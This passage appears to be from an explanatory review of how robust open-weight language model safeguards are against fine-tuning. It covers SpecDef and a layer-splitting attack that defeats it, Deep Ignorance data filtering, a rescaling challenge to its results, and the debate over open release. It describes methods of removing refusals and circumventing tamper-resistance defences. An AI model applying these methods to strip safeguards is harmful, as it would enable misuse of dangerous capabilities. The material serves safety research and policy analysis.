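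An obvious drawback of SpecDef is that it blocks harmless fine-tuning too. It should also give no protection against direction deletion. The added layers cancel SpecDef's change before it reaches the rest of the network, so the refusal direction should be where it was.

The paper then proves that an informed attacker can undo such defences. A layer that multiplies its input by 1,000,000 does the same as two layers that each multiply by 1,000, or six that each multiply by 10. More generally, let M be the largest singular value among a network's n weight matrices. Adding at most (k − 1)n layers is enough to lower the largest singular value to

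M^(1/k)

without changing what the network computes. The model grows in proportion to k, but k itself grows only with the logarithm of M. If the developer squares the factor from a million to a million million, the attacker has to go from six layers to twelve.

A companion theorem extends the result to a broad class of defences. If the inputs are bounded and the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't amplify signals much, a defence that keeps the model's behaviour can only raise the curvature without limit by changing the weight matrices, which splitting layers counters.

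In an experiment on SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model, the attacker had to enlarge the protected model about fourfold when the factor was 100,000, sixfold at a million and tenfold at ten million. At the largest factor, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An attacker could easily handle these increases for a model this small. Enlarging a model with hundreds of billions of parameters tenfold would be beyond the means of most individuals, but not of a government or a large company.

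The theorem limits how large the singular values have to stay, but the evidence that fast training then returns comes from experiments. The theorem also applies only to defences that work through curvature. Rosati and colleagues consider defences that trap the attacker in a bad solution or move the weights far from the attacker's goal, but they dismiss these by citing earlier findings, without proving they can't work. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that don't rely on slow training, such as tying a model to particular hardware, encrypting it, or making sure it never learned the dangerous material.

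### Leaving material out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the last of these. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest filter, they listed terms associated with biological threats and discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering for that version took less than 1% as much computation as training.

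The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. Showing that they lacked the biology knowledge was harder, because a model can score well on WMDP-Bio without it. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a test in which a model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models performed at chance on it.

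They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing topics for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

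O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They put more hope in the difficulty of getting good training material. Producing the WMDP benchmark and its datasets cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous texts might be harder. But nobody knows how good the material has to be for an attack to work, so it is a conjecture that this difficulty would stop attackers.

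Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this. But when they combined fine-tuning with the passages, every defence failed, including those that had resisted each attack separately.

### The dispute over the filtered models

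The results in *Deep Ignorance* are hard to square with the February comparison, in which the strictly filtered model passed 60% after only 126 steps. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged them directly. They used the rescaling of attention weights from the previous section, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. They then fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and kept 100 others for testing. The table gives the accuracy after 293 updates, averaged over three runs:

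| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model the other way made it look as resistant as the filtered one, though its training data had included all the biology. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance results in *Deep Ignorance* are "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Elsewhere in the paper they are more careful, confining the finding to these runs and this amount of training. They say that it limits what filtering can guarantee but does not bear on whether filtering is useful.

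The careful version is better supported. A fair test would give each model the rescaling that speeds it up most, according to the minimum-over-methods argument. The October experiment sped up only the filtered model and compared it with an unmodified unfiltered model. Rescaling might have sped up the unfiltered model just as much, in which case filtering would still have delayed the attacker.

The held-out scores are also inconclusive. The rescaled filtered model scored six percentage points lower than the unfiltered one on 100 questions, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

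It is also not certain what the models learned. The October experiment used all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, including those that a model can answer by shortcuts. The filtered model's original held-out score of 45.3% is about the same as the score from always picking the longest answer. Some of the improvement may therefore be in skill at this kind of test rather than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues had already suspected something similar when one of their attacks raised multiple-choice scores but failed on the test without side-by-side options.

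The October result does mean, however, that 10,000 steps can't be treated as a guaranteed minimum. That figure holds for certain training settings and for the weights as released, and an attacker can easily change both. Researchers still don't know how much filtering slows the best available attack. To find out, they could search for the fastest version of each model, train on scientific text instead of quiz questions, and test on questions without shortcuts.

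### Removing a refusal and supplying a capability

Suppose a model's training data contained no Icelandic, and its developer trained it to refuse requests for translations into Icelandic. Removing the refusal would make the model produce translations, but they would be useless. Getting good ones would also require training the model on Icelandic, or putting a grammar and a dictionary in the prompt.

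An attacker facing such a model has to remove the refusal and supply the capability. Removing the refusal usually takes little work, because the model already has everything else it needs and examples of compliance are easy to write. Supplying the capability requires material that contains it, and the attacker may not know enough to tell good material from bad.

Filtering training data makes it harder to give a model dangerous knowledge, but not to remove its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from an earlier project that had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. They also suggest that a tendency, such as being rude or complying with any request, needs no precise knowledge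 and can arise from almost any text. If they are right, filtering can't make refusal robust, but it can make the loss of refusal less dangerous.

Filtering won't work for every subject. Casper and colleagues point out that it seems to have been ineffective in gpt-oss, and that it is unclear how it could separate abilities as close as attacking and defending computer systems. They also question whether the missing knowledge matters much if a filtered model can find it through web search. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a user who can find the same pages gains little from a model that looks up the answer. But human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same could be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

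### Accidents, casual users and experts

Whether a safeguard is robust enough depends on who might remove it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something else, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. The firm in an earlier section that trained its model on invoices, for example, might have made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

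The effort needed for the easiest attack is the wrong measure for accidental removal of safety training, because nobody is looking for the easiest attack. A developer could instead measure, before release, how often the safeguard survives ordinary changes. For example, it might have to survive 95 of 100 typical fine-tuning jobs, on material such as business letters, program code and medical notes. A defence could pass this test even if a skilled attacker could defeat it in an hour. The February paper describes its own method as useful mainly for cases of this kind. SpecDef would also prevent accidental removal, but only by blocking all fine-tuning, including legitimate jobs.

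Casual users want the safeguard gone but have little skill or money. A defence that takes expertise to remove may not stop them, because one expert can remove it and upload the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A casual user often only has to find such a copy, however much work went into making it.

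Protection against casual users therefore depends on the websites that host models as well as on training. Tools that trace a model's ancestry from its weights could help these sites find modified copies. Current tools mostly compare models in pairs, so mapping a large hosting site would take millions of comparisons. They also work poorly on models that blend several ancestors.

A safeguard can at most make removal expensive for determined experts. The February paper excludes attackers who could train an equivalent model from scratch, since nothing in the published weights could stop them. Against everyone else, a safeguard succeeds if removing it costs more than the attacker can afford, or more than another way of reaching the same goal. To guarantee this, developers would have to establish a minimum cost for every removal method, including combinations of methods and methods nobody has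 invented yet. Rosati and colleagues know of no defence against fine-tuning with such a guarantee. They expect that high training costs would deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state developing weapons.

### The case for open release

If refusals are this easy to remove, perhaps developers shouldn't publish the weights of capable models. But according to Casper and colleagues, publishing them also allows independent safety research on models close to the frontier, widens access to the technology and makes power less concentrated. Outsiders couldn't have run most of the experiments on refusal directions without published weights.

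The economic case for open-weight models is plausible but indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but acknowledge there is little evidence about open-weight models. The two may differ, since publishing weights without the training data and code reveals much less about how a system works.

A supporter of open release can accept all the measurements above and still object that removal cost is the wrong thing to measure. On this view, we should measure how much more harm people could do with the model than with a search engine, another open model or a jailbroken closed model. If the model adds little, it doesn't matter that someone can delete its refusals for $5, and if it adds a lot, refusals were never going to be enough. Casper and colleagues, who want a mixture of open and closed models, agree that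 nobody yet knows how much risk open weights add.

This reply implies that developers should judge a model by what it can do without refusals, which means removing them and testing the model before release. Critics of open release could also accept this. OpenAI did something like it with gpt-oss, which it fine-tuned for harmful purposes as a test before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test.

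The two sides are more likely to disagree about how far to trust the result. When users found in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI withdrew the update. It can't withdraw gpt-oss, because people keep their own copies. A test before release also covers only the methods available at the time, and later techniques may get more out of the same weights. Someone who expects these techniques to improve a lot has reason to want a wide margin of safety, but may accept a narrow one if they also expect defences in the rest of society to improve just as fast.

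As a compromise, Özcan and colleagues propose widening access in stages as evidence of safety accumulates. A developer could, for instance, let selected researchers use and modify a model before anyone can download it. This would give outsiders time to find attacks that require few resources while the developer can still respond. It would also delay research by everyone else, and someone would have to choose the researchers.
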